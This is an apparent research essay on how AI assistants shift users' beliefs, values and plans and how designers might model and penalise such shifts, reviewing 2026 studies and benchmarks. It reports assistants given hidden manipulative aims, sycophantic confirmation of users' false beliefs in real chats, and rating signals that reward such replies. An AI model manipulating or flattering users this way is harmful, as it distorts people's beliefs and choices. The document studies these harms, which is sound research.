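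The tablets are worth nothing to Hanna if the result shows that her iron is normal, and 8 if it shows that her iron is low. No result could settle a taste in this way. If she had come to value relief at 30, a normal result would still reduce the tablets' value to zero, but no laboratory test could determine whether relief deserves 30 or 10.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes changes in what people want as a means to an end from changes in their values. The first kind happens when people learn something, and a system could handle it by aiming at what they would want if they were better informed, though that is a demanding standard. This standard doesn't help when a person's values change through drift, deliberate choice or a transforming experience, because the new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones.

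Experiments on persuasion have the same ambiguity. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) separates a person's informational state from their motivational state. In one experiment, participants completed a survey on how much they cared about things like the safety of language models, the speed of development and public trust, then chose between proposals. A persuader could succeed by revealing the right facts or by changing what the participant cared about. Success was measured by whether the participant chose the persuader's proposal, which did not distinguish between the two methods.

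### Values can conflict without a common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept. Saying that Hanna prefers tablets to no tablets only ranks two options. It could mean that she tends to choose tablets, likes them more or judges them better all things considered, and it doesn't give her reasons. Values such as health, beauty or honesty are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate a thing. On this view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons as needed. Without those reasons, a system will struggle to predict what someone would want among options they have never faced. For example, Hanna dislikes depending on pills, but whether she would accept an iron infusion or a steak depends on what she has against pills.

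Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' other objection is that some values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be weighed on a common scale. They give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option, yet not regard them as equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments that found such gaps in real people.

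A preference vector can't contain a gap, where a person neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good. The dot product gives each option a single number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Suppose staying scores (9, 2) on freedom and security, and leaving scores (2, 9). If the person weights both equally, with a vector of (0.5, 0.5), each option comes to 5.5. If a small grant then makes staying slightly safer, at (9, 3), its total rises to 6, so according to the vector the person should now clearly prefer to stay. Yet someone torn between freedom and security would probably still be torn after the grant.

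In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested how easily conversations change people's values when they aren't meant to persuade. They gave 200 US adults a series of real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. Participants wrote advice for the person concerned and then filled in part of a standard values questionnaire. For the second dilemma, three groups first spent up to ten minutes discussing it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help people reason and never to recommend anything or argue for a value. A control group instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

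All three conversation groups moved towards what the questionnaire's theory calls personal focus (achievement, power and independence) and away from social focus (tradition, security and concern for others). They shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale relative to the control group (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). The shift had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI. Participants' ratings of the assistant didn't predict how far they had moved.

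By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports lasting changes from a chatbot that did set out to persuade. The 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, and the chatbot argued for moving each rating towards the other end. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and then to 6.81 two weeks later. Participants found it no more convincing than a neutral chatbot. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, which is the direction the chatbot was pushing, so drift could explain some of the change. The researchers report that further checks ruled this out.

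The two results could both be correct, because one experiment measured how people rank their values in general and the other measured their verdicts on the specific cases they had discussed with the chatbot. Someone might keep a new verdict on a case for weeks while their broader priorities return to normal within half an hour. If so, a designer who wants to protect "values" has to specify whether they mean general priorities or verdicts on particular cases.

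### Self-conceptions change how people read evidence about themselves

A self-conception consists largely of beliefs, some of which can be true or false. One is Hanna's confidence in her own bodily impressions, which she could test by writing down her hunches and checking them. This belief deserves separate treatment because it affects how she weighs other evidence. Once she trusts her impressions more, she gives every good day more weight, and if the blood test contradicts her, she has a reason to doubt the test. Misplaced confidence can therefore lead her to dismiss the evidence that would correct it, which a mistaken estimate of her iron level can't do alone.

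People also judge what an AI tells them about themselves by what they already think. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) gave participants AI rewrites of their personal stories that reinterpreted events. Whether they accepted a rewrite depended largely on how authentic it felt. On a five-point scale, the rewrites scored an average of 1.29 points lower than participants' own versions for fit with their current self, and some participants toned down language they found too assertive or positive. Some also felt empowered when the text resembled the person they hoped to become. So flattery doesn't always work, and it may work best when it matches what someone already wishes were true.

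More gradual influence may meet less resistance. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, had 92 people rate themselves on 20 traits before and after talking with GPT-4o for about nine minutes on average. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers. Among participants who discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if money were no object, self-ratings moved closer to the model's. Longer conversations were associated with larger shifts, and participants whose ratings shifted more towards the model's also enjoyed the conversation more. Participants gave their second ratings straight after the chat, so we don't know whether the change lasted.

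Trait ratings capture only part of how people see themselves. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) argues that people also understand themselves through a story about their lives, and that a chatbot can help write it by asking questions and offering interpretations, much as a friend might. Hanna's trait ratings could all stay the same while her story changed from "I've been working too hard" to "I've been ill for years and nobody noticed."

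### Plans bind later choices

In the fourth version of the story, Hanna still takes a tablet on day 40 only because of something she decided on day 1. A list of how much she likes things now does not include that decision.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related point about reinforcement learning, where each step gets its own reward and the rewards are added up. Such a sum can't represent the wish to keep a promise unless each state includes a record of what the person promised. They note that researchers also have other ways to represent intentions, such as partial plans, which fix some steps and leave the rest open.

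An AI's effect on what people do can also differ from its effect on what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared how AI conversations changed attitudes with how they changed behaviour, such as signing a petition. Across eight persuasion strategies, the two effects were barely related (a correlation of 0.18). Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to sign. Eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate link, but an earlier study in the same paper had found no link either. An assistant that took care not to change people's opinions could still have a large effect on what they did.

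### Would a richer vector be enough?

The best reply is that a model can have more than one entry per item. Designers could record the chance Hanna gives an outcome separately from the value she places on it, which would distinguish (0.6, 10) from (0.2, 30) even though both multiply to 6. They could add her confidence in her own impressions and a marker for each plan. Or they could use a utility function over whole histories, which assigns a number to each complete course of events, including whether she kept her promises.

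The reply is fairly strong. Separate entries for chance and worth resolve the central example, and short lists of numbers can be enough to detect changes that matter. Rahman and colleagues summarised each participant's values in four scores, Li and colleagues used 20 for self-conception, and both found shifts. But once the list includes beliefs and plans, it is no longer a preference vector, and the designers need a different rule for each kind of entry. For instance, they might welcome a change in the chance entry if it brought her closer to the truth, but be wary of any change in the worth entry.

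Researchers also have to choose how to measure the distance between two sets of ratings, and their choice can hide some changes. Li and colleagues add up the changes across all 20 traits, so a 20-point change on one trait counts the same as a one-point change on every trait. Rahman and colleagues subtract each person's average rating before comparing their values, because a person who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as one who rates everything 3. That makes sense for studying priorities, but someone who came to care less about everything by the same amount would show no change.

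Adding entries to a preference vector doesn't help represent incommensurable values as long as the dot product combines them into one total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representations that avoid a single total, such as a reward whose components are kept separate, or an interval. If staying is worth between 3 and 8 and leaving between 4 and 7, for example, neither is clearly better. They also propose modelling a decision in three stages, called Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide. A person first judges the options by each value separately, then weighs those judgments against each other as far as the situation allows, and then acts on the resulting ranking, even if it has gaps. A reward with several components could serve as the first stage.

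This would separate two changes that even the (chance, worth) pair doesn't distinguish. Hanna might come to think that tablets involve less dependence than she had feared, which is a change in the first stage. Or she might still think they make her dependent but decide that the dependence matters less when she's this tired, which is a change in the second.

The first stage is hard because judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a fixed list of features can replace this reasoning. They suggest that language models could approximate it, because these models have learned from a great deal of text how people use words such as "helpful".

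A utility function over whole histories has the opposite problem from a short vector, because it can express almost anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Perhaps this person likes apples more. But a function that assigns 1 to exactly this sequence and 0 to every other fits the evidence just as well, and it doesn't help predict what they'll buy next. Many such functions are also too complex for anyone to maximise or even calculate, which makes them poor models of how people decide. They also rank every pair of histories, so they can't represent gaps in a person's preferences either.

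This flexibility makes it impossible to measure induced shifts. Suppose Hanna did not take the tablets until an assistant frightened her, and has taken them ever since. A preference function that always favoured "no tablets before the conversation, tablets after it" fits her behaviour perfectly without any change in her preferences. The same method can represent any manipulation as something the person wanted all along.

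The reply shows that almost any part of a person could be represented formally. But the preference vector was useful because it was short and a model could learn from users' choices how it moves, and each extension gives up some of these advantages. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the same trade-off affects any representation of preferences. They still want compact representations, though for general assistants they would aim for norms suited to the assistant's role.

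### What is at stake in real chats

If a richer model can't include everything, its designers have to decide which parts of the user to put first. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence from real use. The study, led by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025.

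They ask whether a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead the person to think that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into putting economic needs above nature, without misleading them about the facts. Or the person might know the facts and care about the forest, but let the assistant draft a public comment that doesn't reflect their position. The researchers follow Schwartz's account of values and explicitly exclude shallow preferences about particular cases.

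A transcript seldom shows a person's true values, so the study mostly measures the potential for harm. A user's beliefs are at risk when the assistant confirms or invents something false, and their values and actions are at risk when they hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to it. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the potential for harm in the rest from none to severe.

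Severe potential for distorted beliefs was rare, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and actions was rarer, but still above 0.01% for each. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion was much more common when people discussed their own lives. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

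The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages the assistant wrote for them, and then said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no actual distortion of value judgments, but they warn against reading this as good news. The method works only if the person notices the problem and returns to the same conversation to say so, and someone whose values have shifted may never see anything to regret.

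The assistant agreed too eagerly with what the user already suspected far more often than it made things up, which it seldom did. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling, but the user's own identity and abilities also came up often, so part of the problem of self-conception is a problem of belief.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to those with moderate or severe potential, for all three kinds. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted or judged against their own values, probably because the researchers often recognised such cases by the users' regret. Training on ratings might therefore discourage some bad advice about actions while rewarding replies that leave users with false beliefs they never notice.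 Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model on 360 artificial prompts. Selecting the responses it scored highest made distorting replies neither much more nor much less common, which is better than the raw ratings would suggest.

These figures are rough, and they all concern one company's product. The rates of distortion come from a single week, while the rated conversations span about a year. The researchers judged each conversation separately, so they would miss influence that builds up over months. The grading model came within one level of human graders more than 95% of the time, but that is easy to achieve on a scale with only four levels. The researchers also chose their categories in advance, so the absence of a category for tastes isn't a finding. The study does establish that beliefs, value judgments and actions can each go wrong in recognisable ways, and that the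 harm people recognise themselves is mostly in their actions.

### An early proposal and its obstacle

Soon after the recommender method appeared, a writer on an AI safety forum proposed using it in reward learning, where a system learns what people want from their feedback. The writer worried that such a system could change the people it learns from. A cooking robot, for example, could avoid baking cakes by persuading its owner to order toast instead.

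The writer saw that data on how people change during this process would be hard to get, and returned to the problem in a later post about beliefs. A recommender company has years of slates and picks, but for many kinds of belief nobody has a comparable record of what people thought before and after hearing an argument. To create one, researchers might have to expose people to exactly the manipulation that they want to prevent. The writer also doubted that a path-specific objective would work for beliefs, because it requires designers to separate the part they want to protect from the rest, and beliefs depend on each other too closely for that. (Some formal models avoid the split by letting a person's whole cognitive state change.)

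The data problem has eased a little since then. Rahman and colleagues measured people's values before and after conversations with an assistant that had no instructions to persuade, so researchers can collect such data without deliberately manipulating people. But the study had 200 participants and followed them for about half an hour. Chat companies have millions of conversations, but these contain only what people chose to type.

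## Inferring a person's state from what they say

Designers can't read a person's beliefs directly from what they type, so they have to assume something about how people in a given state of mind talk. The recommender method needs the same kind of assumption, even though clicks are easier to interpret than sentences. That assumption is the choice model, which Carroll and colleagues call "almost a necessity".

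### Several tastes can fit the same clicks

Marek, the news reader with the preference vector (0.8, 0.3), picks a dry article over a sensational one about 60% of the time when β is 1. Under the logit formula, that figure depends only on the difference between the two articles' values, 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.4. A reader with the vector (0.5, 0), who gets nothing from sensational content, has the same difference (0.45 − 0.05) and so picks the dry article equally often. A company that watched both readers make this choice forever would learn the 60% exactly but still couldn't tell them apart. It could eventually do so by offering other articles, though this could take a while. Given the dry article and a mixed one, (0.6, 0.5), for example, Marek picks the dry one 53% of the time and the other reader 54%.

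More data doesn't remove every ambiguity. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive dataset would be enough to recover what the person wants, or something that leads to the same behaviour. Even that dataset wouldn't reveal that Marek had come to enjoy every article less by the same amount, because his picks wouldn't change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which ambiguities remain when people make a sequence of choices with logit-style noise. They are fairly benign, because they move rewards around without changing how a person's possible actions compare.

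The formula also adds information that the clicks don't contain. If Marek always picked the dry article, the company would know that he prefers it but not by how much. The company can infer the strength of his preference from a 60:40 split only because the formula converts splits into differences. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), this inference depends on the precise form of the noise, and many other forms wouldn't allow it.

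Without a choice model, clicks show almost nothing about tastes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into what a person wants and a planner, the procedure that turns wants into actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants. Marek's picks could come from a reader who likes dry news and chooses fairly sensibly, or from one with the opposite tastes who tends to choose what he dislikes, since reversing the signs of both u and β gives the same 60%. They could also come from a reader who wants nothing and happens to click in this pattern.

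Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest of these explanations won't pick out the sensible one, because the reversed explanation is about as simple and others, such as that the reader wants nothing, are simpler still. More observation can't help, since their argument already assumes perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour. Designers have to assume something the data can't show, such as that people mostly pick what they like. Carroll and colleagues mention that designers could avoid such an assumption by predicting and penalising changes in behaviour alone, but then the company has no estimate of the preferences it wanted to protect.

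Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that someone can construct a small error in the assumed model of behaviour that causes an arbitrarily large error in the inferred preferences. Under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the preferences grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), people's irrationality damaged the inference much less than wrongly assuming logit-style choice did. For example, a short-sighted person who heads for a small reward nearby may not have seen the larger one further off, but under the logit formula their choice implies that the larger one isn't worth much more to them.

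Designers can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of someone who buys peanuts at a supermarket. An observer who misjudges what else was available may misread the purchase and, in the worst case, infer nearly the opposite of the person's real preferences. A recommender company knows which items it showed, but nobody knows which replies a person in a conversation considered before typing one.

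### What "you're right" is worth

Suppose an assistant has spent several messages arguing that Hanna is probably short of iron, and she replies "you're right". She may have changed her mind, or she may be being polite, too tired to argue, or keen to move on to what she should cook this week. If the assistant's last message ended with "Does that make sense?", agreeing is also the easiest way to reply.

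Say the chance that the argument changed her mind was 0.3 before she replied. Of people whose minds have changed, 90% say "you're right", and so do 50% of people whose minds haven't. Then

P(changed, given "you're right") = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.62 ≈ 0.44

Hanna more likely than not still has her doubts. A designer who wrongly assumed that only 10% of unconvinced people say "you're right" would calculate a probability of 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79 that the assistant had persuaded her.

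The designer might notice that something was wrong, because their figures imply that 34% of users will say "you're right" when in fact 62% do. But counting how often users say it can't show which figure to correct, however many users there are. The designer could keep the 10% and raise the 0.3 to 0.65, which also gives 62%, since 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.62. The probability that Hanna has changed her mind is then 0.94. If 0.3 was correct, a shift penalty based on 0.65 would penalise the assistant for more than twice as much persuasion as took place.

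Open conversation has no agreed equivalent of the logit formula for slates, though researchers have formulas for parts of it. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) models a speaker who wants to inform the listener, be kind and make a good impression. The model closely predicts what people say in socially sensitive situations. It could help designers estimate the 50% if they knew how much Hanna cares about being kind to a chatbot.

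The evidence on that is mixed. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) cite earlier work in which people rated a computer tutor more favourably in its presence than away from it. In their own experiment, people made more effort to please an interviewer labelled human than one labelled a computer. *Are People Polite to Computers*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the original politeness study. That attempt used robots and failed. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer treat computers as social beings, while those aged 43 to 51 still do. The right figure for Hanna may therefore depend on her age.

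A person's purpose is just as easy to misjudge. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) models a listener who must infer how many future decisions a speaker has in mind. A listener who assumes too many overgeneralises, and does worse than one who takes the words literally. If Hanna says "just pick one for me", she may mean only this packet of tablets. A listener who treats the number of decisions as unknown draws more cautious conclusions and avoids this error. The same approach works for "you're right". A designer who thought 10% and 50% were equally likely would average them to 30% and get a probability of 0.56.

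### Asking directly

The assistant could ask Hanna how likely she now thinks it is that she's short of iron. Someone who still had doubts might say "you're right" out of courtesy, but would be less likely to claim a probability of 75%. If the question cut the share of misleading answers from 50% to 10%, 0.79 would be the correct figure. Asking the same question before and after a conversation measures the shift in belief, and designers also need that measurement to predict future shifts.

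But the question may affect the answer. Hanna may never have put a number on her belief about her iron level, and having said 75%, she may feel committed to it. Being asked about a medical cause could also make her take the possibility more seriously. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method, which assumes that people have fixed preferences to discover. Researchers can partly address the problem by asking the same questions of a control group that hasn't had the conversation, as Rahman and colleagues did in their study of values. A company could do this with a random sample of its users.

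People's answers may also depend on who asks. If people do soften their opinion of a computer when that computer asks for it, a questionnaire outside the chat should get franker answers than the assistant would. People don't seem to mind being interviewed by an AI. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents who knew that their interviewer was an AI rated it above the midpoint of the scale for being polite, motivating, clear and impartial, and they found the interview relaxed and natural. But people can still give inaccurate answers in an interview they find pleasant.

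Companies already routinely ask users whether they liked a reply, but a thumbs-up is a poor guide to what someone believes, because it depends on both the reply's quality and how far the user agrees with it. Suppose 20% of users give a thumbs-up to any reply, another 40% do so if it's accurate, and another 40% if it agrees with them. An accurate reply that contradicts Hanna and an inaccurate one that agrees with her both have a 60% chance of a thumbs-up. If her opinion moves towards the assistant's, her ratings will rise even though the replies are no better.

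### How well models follow a user who changes

Three benchmarks from 2026 test whether language models can track how a user changes. Researchers, annotators or language models, rather than real users, wrote the user's side of every conversation, so the tests have an answer key that no real chat would have.

*BeliefShift*, published by Myakala, Agrawal and Manche in March 2026, is the closest work to Hanna's case. They built 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, divided equally among health, politics, personal values and product preferences. Annotators wrote 40% of the histories and a language model wrote the rest. Between sessions, the user's belief might stay the same, change because of new evidence, contradict an earlier statement or come under pressure without new evidence. Annotators then read each session and scored the user's position on five to eight topics from −1 to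 1, and the models had to predict those scores.

The main measure divides a model's error by the size of the change in belief and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the annotators think a user has moved from −0.4 to 0.2 on iron tablets. A model that puts the user at 0.1 is wrong by 0.1 on a change of 0.6 and scores 0.83. GPT-4o achieved the best result, also 0.83, when the researchers added the five most relevant earlier sessions to its input. It scored 0.71 without them. All seven models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

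A high score shows that a model reads a transcript much as the annotators do. If a scripted user types "you're right", the annotators also have to judge whether the user means it, and the models get credit for matching their judgment. Myakala and colleagues further conclude that models which track real changes well tend to change users' beliefs. Their test can't show this, because the models only read finished transcripts and could not influence anyone. Their printed formula for resistance to drift is also flawed, because it gives a perfect score whenever the annotated belief stays the same, whatever the model predicts.

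*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) treats each message as partial and noisy evidence of a hidden user state, much as Carroll and colleagues treat a click. Its 400 scenarios concern everyday circumstances, and experts checked and edited the model-written dialogues. In one example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant should infer it.

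In some scenarios, the later message bears on the same fact as the earlier one, as when someone who said they live in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. Others involve a knock-on change, like the broken leg. Chao and colleagues put three kinds of question to each model. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% correctly overall, but its results varied widely:

| Kind of question | Same fact changes | Knock-on change |
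|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on the new fact without mentioning it | 71% | 55% |

A designer who only wants to measure how a user has changed can ask the model directly, so the top row matters most to them, and its score is far higher than the overall score. The other rows matter for how the assistant treats the user. Gemini could usually tell that someone had stopped cycling, but would often still draw up a bike maintenance plan if the request assumed daily rides. Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that decides, as each session arrives, which stored facts are out of date. It raised the score of a much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68.0%.

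The third benchmark is about what a user wants done. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026) turns standard problems in maths, database queries, web search and programming into scripted conversations of up to seven turns. The user adds details, revises them and switches tasks, each twice, and ends with the original problem, so the original answer key still applies. GPT 5.5 solved 99.0% of the maths problems when each was given in a single message, but only 80.5% in the conversations. On database queries it fell from 80% to 71%.

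Part of the loss comes from misunderstanding the user. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted, it was right 96% of the time after two revised details but only 82% of the time after two changes of task. Acting on the request is a separate difficulty, since GPT 5.5 did worse on database queries over several turns than in a single turn, even when the researchers restated the user's exact request at every turn. The users in these tests announce every change with phrases like "Wait, I forgot to mention", whereas people seldom announce a change of belief so clearly and may not have noticed it themselves.

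### Is a sentence still better than a click?

Although the "you're right" example doesn't show it, language has a large advantage over clicks, because a message can answer several questions at once while a choice between two articles answers one yes-or-no question. Hanna might write, "My blood test came back low, so I'll take the tablets until spring, but I still hate depending on pills." That gives her belief and the reason for it, her plan, and a value that hasn't changed. A message like this could also show which of the four kinds of conversation led her to take the tablets, which we couldn't learn just from seeing her take them.

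Several experiments have inferred preferences from language with some success. The learner in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) used teachers' free-form comments, assuming that a teacher who mentions "pink circles" without praise or criticism probably likes them, and that features never mentioned probably don't matter. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) found a modest gain from considering both what a speaker wants done now and what they prefer in general (a score of 59.1, against 57.8 for general preferences alone). In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), models that allowed for a speaker's aims learned more from real participants than a model that took their words literally. The participants also often chose a true statement when another statement would have earned a higher reward, so people may be more truthful than some models of communication assume.

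These tasks were simple, and the speakers had good reason to make themselves understood, whereas Hanna isn't trying to teach the assistant what she believes. No one seems to have directly compared the preferences inferred from people's clicks with those inferred from the same people's remarks yet.

More text also won't correct a wrong assumption about how people talk. Suppose 90% of convinced people and 50% of unconvinced people say "you're right" on any given occasion. If each "you're right" were independent evidence, three of them would raise the probability that Hanna had changed her mind from 0.3 to 0.71. But if the unconvinced people who say it are agreeable and say it every time, the convinced people who say it are just as consistent, and everyone else never says it, then the first raises the probability to 0.44 and the next two add nothing. A designer who assumed independence and a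 rate of 10% among unconvinced people would reach 0.97 after two.

Knowing Hanna's habits would help. Her "you're right" means little if she also says it when the assistant contradicts itself, but a lot if she argues whenever she disagrees. A long conversation can reveal these habits, which a record of clicks can't. Designers would still have to check their estimates, including any they read from a language model's internal activations, against something other than her agreement, such as whether she goes for the blood test.

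## Predicting how a conversation will change someone

A shift penalty applies to changes that haven't happened yet, under a policy that nobody has deployed. To apply one, designers have to know what Hanna believes today and also predict how a reply would change her before the assistant sends it. Carroll and colleagues showed that a network can learn to make such predictions for simulated users of a recommender. Prediction is harder in conversation because the assistant can say almost anything.

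### Six slates and open-ended replies

In the recommender experiment, a policy chose one of six slates at each of ten steps, which allows 6^10 sequences, or about 60 million. The network was trained on 7,500 histories, so nearly all of these sequences were absent from its training data. When Carroll and colleagues used it to forecast how the tastes of 1,000 simulated users would change under a random recommender, the average forecast was still close to the true average. The training data didn't include that exact policy, but it did include a similar one.

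A conversation can unfold in far more ways. If an assistant writes 26 sentences and chooses between only two wordings for each, there are about 67 million possible versions (2^26). Real assistants choose among thousands of words at every point, and users have just as much choice in what they write.

The network didn't need to be trained on every sequence, though, because each slate was a mix of content centred on one direction of a circle, and slates with similar directions had similar effects. Sentences have no obvious equivalent of that circle. "Your iron is probably low" and "your iron is possibly low" differ by one word but could leave Hanna with quite different beliefs, while two very different explanations of the same blood test could have the same effect.

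Pretrained language models might avoid this problem. They have learned from huge amounts of text which wordings mean nearly the same thing, and that text includes many people arguing, giving in and refusing to change their minds. A designer might therefore not need data on how people responded to a particular reply. The designer could give a model the conversation and have it predict how far Hanna's belief will move, or use the model as a user simulator and have it play her. Researchers tested both approaches in 2026.

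### Can a model tell how far someone moved?

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the first approach. Its dataset, PUPPET, comes from 1,035 participants in the US and UK. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. They then chatted with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again.

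The researchers randomly assigned people to six versions of the assistant. Four versions had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Two of those had a harmful aim, such as making the person depend on the assistant, and two had a benign one. The remaining two versions had no hidden aim. Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, in one direction or the other. A harmful aim doubled the odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief.

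Four language models then predicted each participant's second rating from the transcript, the statement and the first rating. In a further run, they also received the participant's profile, which included age, education, personality and values. The last row of the table gives the error from always guessing that the rating won't change.

| Predictor | Correlation with actual change | Correlation when given a profile | Average error without a profile (points) |
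|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 | 14.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.43 | 16.55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.41 | 15.87 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 15.64 |
| Always guessing "no change" | none | none | 15.7 |

The correlations show that the models could partly predict who moved and in which direction. But a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between people. GPT-4o's average error was less than 10% lower than that of the "no change" guess, and two of the other models did slightly worse than that guess. By another standard measure, which gives extra weight to large errors, the typical error was 20 to 22 points. Profiles noticeably improved only DeepSeek's predictions.

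Some of this error may be unavoidable, because people don't put a slider in exactly the same place twice. Everyone in PUPPET had a conversation, so the data can't show how much of the movement was noise. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with voice assistants, the control group's opinions before and after correlated at 0.94. Ordinary assistants need forecasts too, because in that experiment an assistant with no instruction to take a side moved opinions by 0.37 points on a scale from −5 to 5, about as much as one instructed to argue in the opposite direction (0.38).

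Shen and colleagues also tested whether nine existing scores, covering qualities such as deception, fairness and manipulative tactics, could predict how much a conversation changed people's beliefs. Eight of the scores had correlations with belief change between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. Gentle steering can change someone's beliefs a lot without any tactic that a detector would recognise, even though a conversation full of manipulative language can leave them unchanged.

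The predictors had an easier task than designers would, because they read the finished conversation, including all the participant's replies to the assistant. Designers would need a forecast before the person replies. However, these models are old by now, and newer ones may predict better.

### Do newer models do better?

Newer models have done little better than guessing on a related task. ChangeMyView is a forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and mark the replies that change their mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned the mark. Eight models played the person who wrote the post and judged each reply separately. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o mini was right 54% of the time and GPT-5.5, the best of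 the eight, 59%.

The models were also more likely to be persuaded by replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people were more likely to be persuaded by replies that introduced new vocabulary. This bears on whether language models can identify which wordings have the same effect on people. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so checking one model against another could falsely reassure a designer.

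No model could have scored 100%, because a missing mark is weak evidence that a reply failed to persuade. The poster may have skipped the reply, or another reply may already have changed their mind. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports a better result with the same kind of marks. A language model's scores were good at separating the replies that had changed someone's view from the rest. Scoring replies doesn't require a cutoff for what counts as persuasive, which several models in the forum test got wrong. GLM-4.7, for example, rejected far too many successful replies, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted far too many unsuccessful ones. A model that could only rank replies would still help a designer choose the less persuasive of two, but a shift penalty also requires an estimate of how large the shift is.

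### Language models in the role of the user

A user simulator has to supply the user's side of a conversation as well as judge a finished exchange. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated people with the real people they were meant to represent. In the study, 391 UK participants gave their stance on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For each topic, they then read three Reddit comments and gave their stance again. Six models played each participant, and were given the same comments along with the participant's starting stance, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality.

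The average error ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.68 and GPT-5.2 at 0.73. Only Llama's errors were clearly biased in one direction. GPT-5 Mini missed individual participants by an average of 0.82 points, but its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, so its average prediction was off by only 0.01.

The models also got the pattern of change wrong. Real participants often kept their stance but moved further when they changed it, while the models predicted small changes for more people. The models' rankings of the most convincing comments had no relation to the participants' own (correlations between −0.04 and 0.02).

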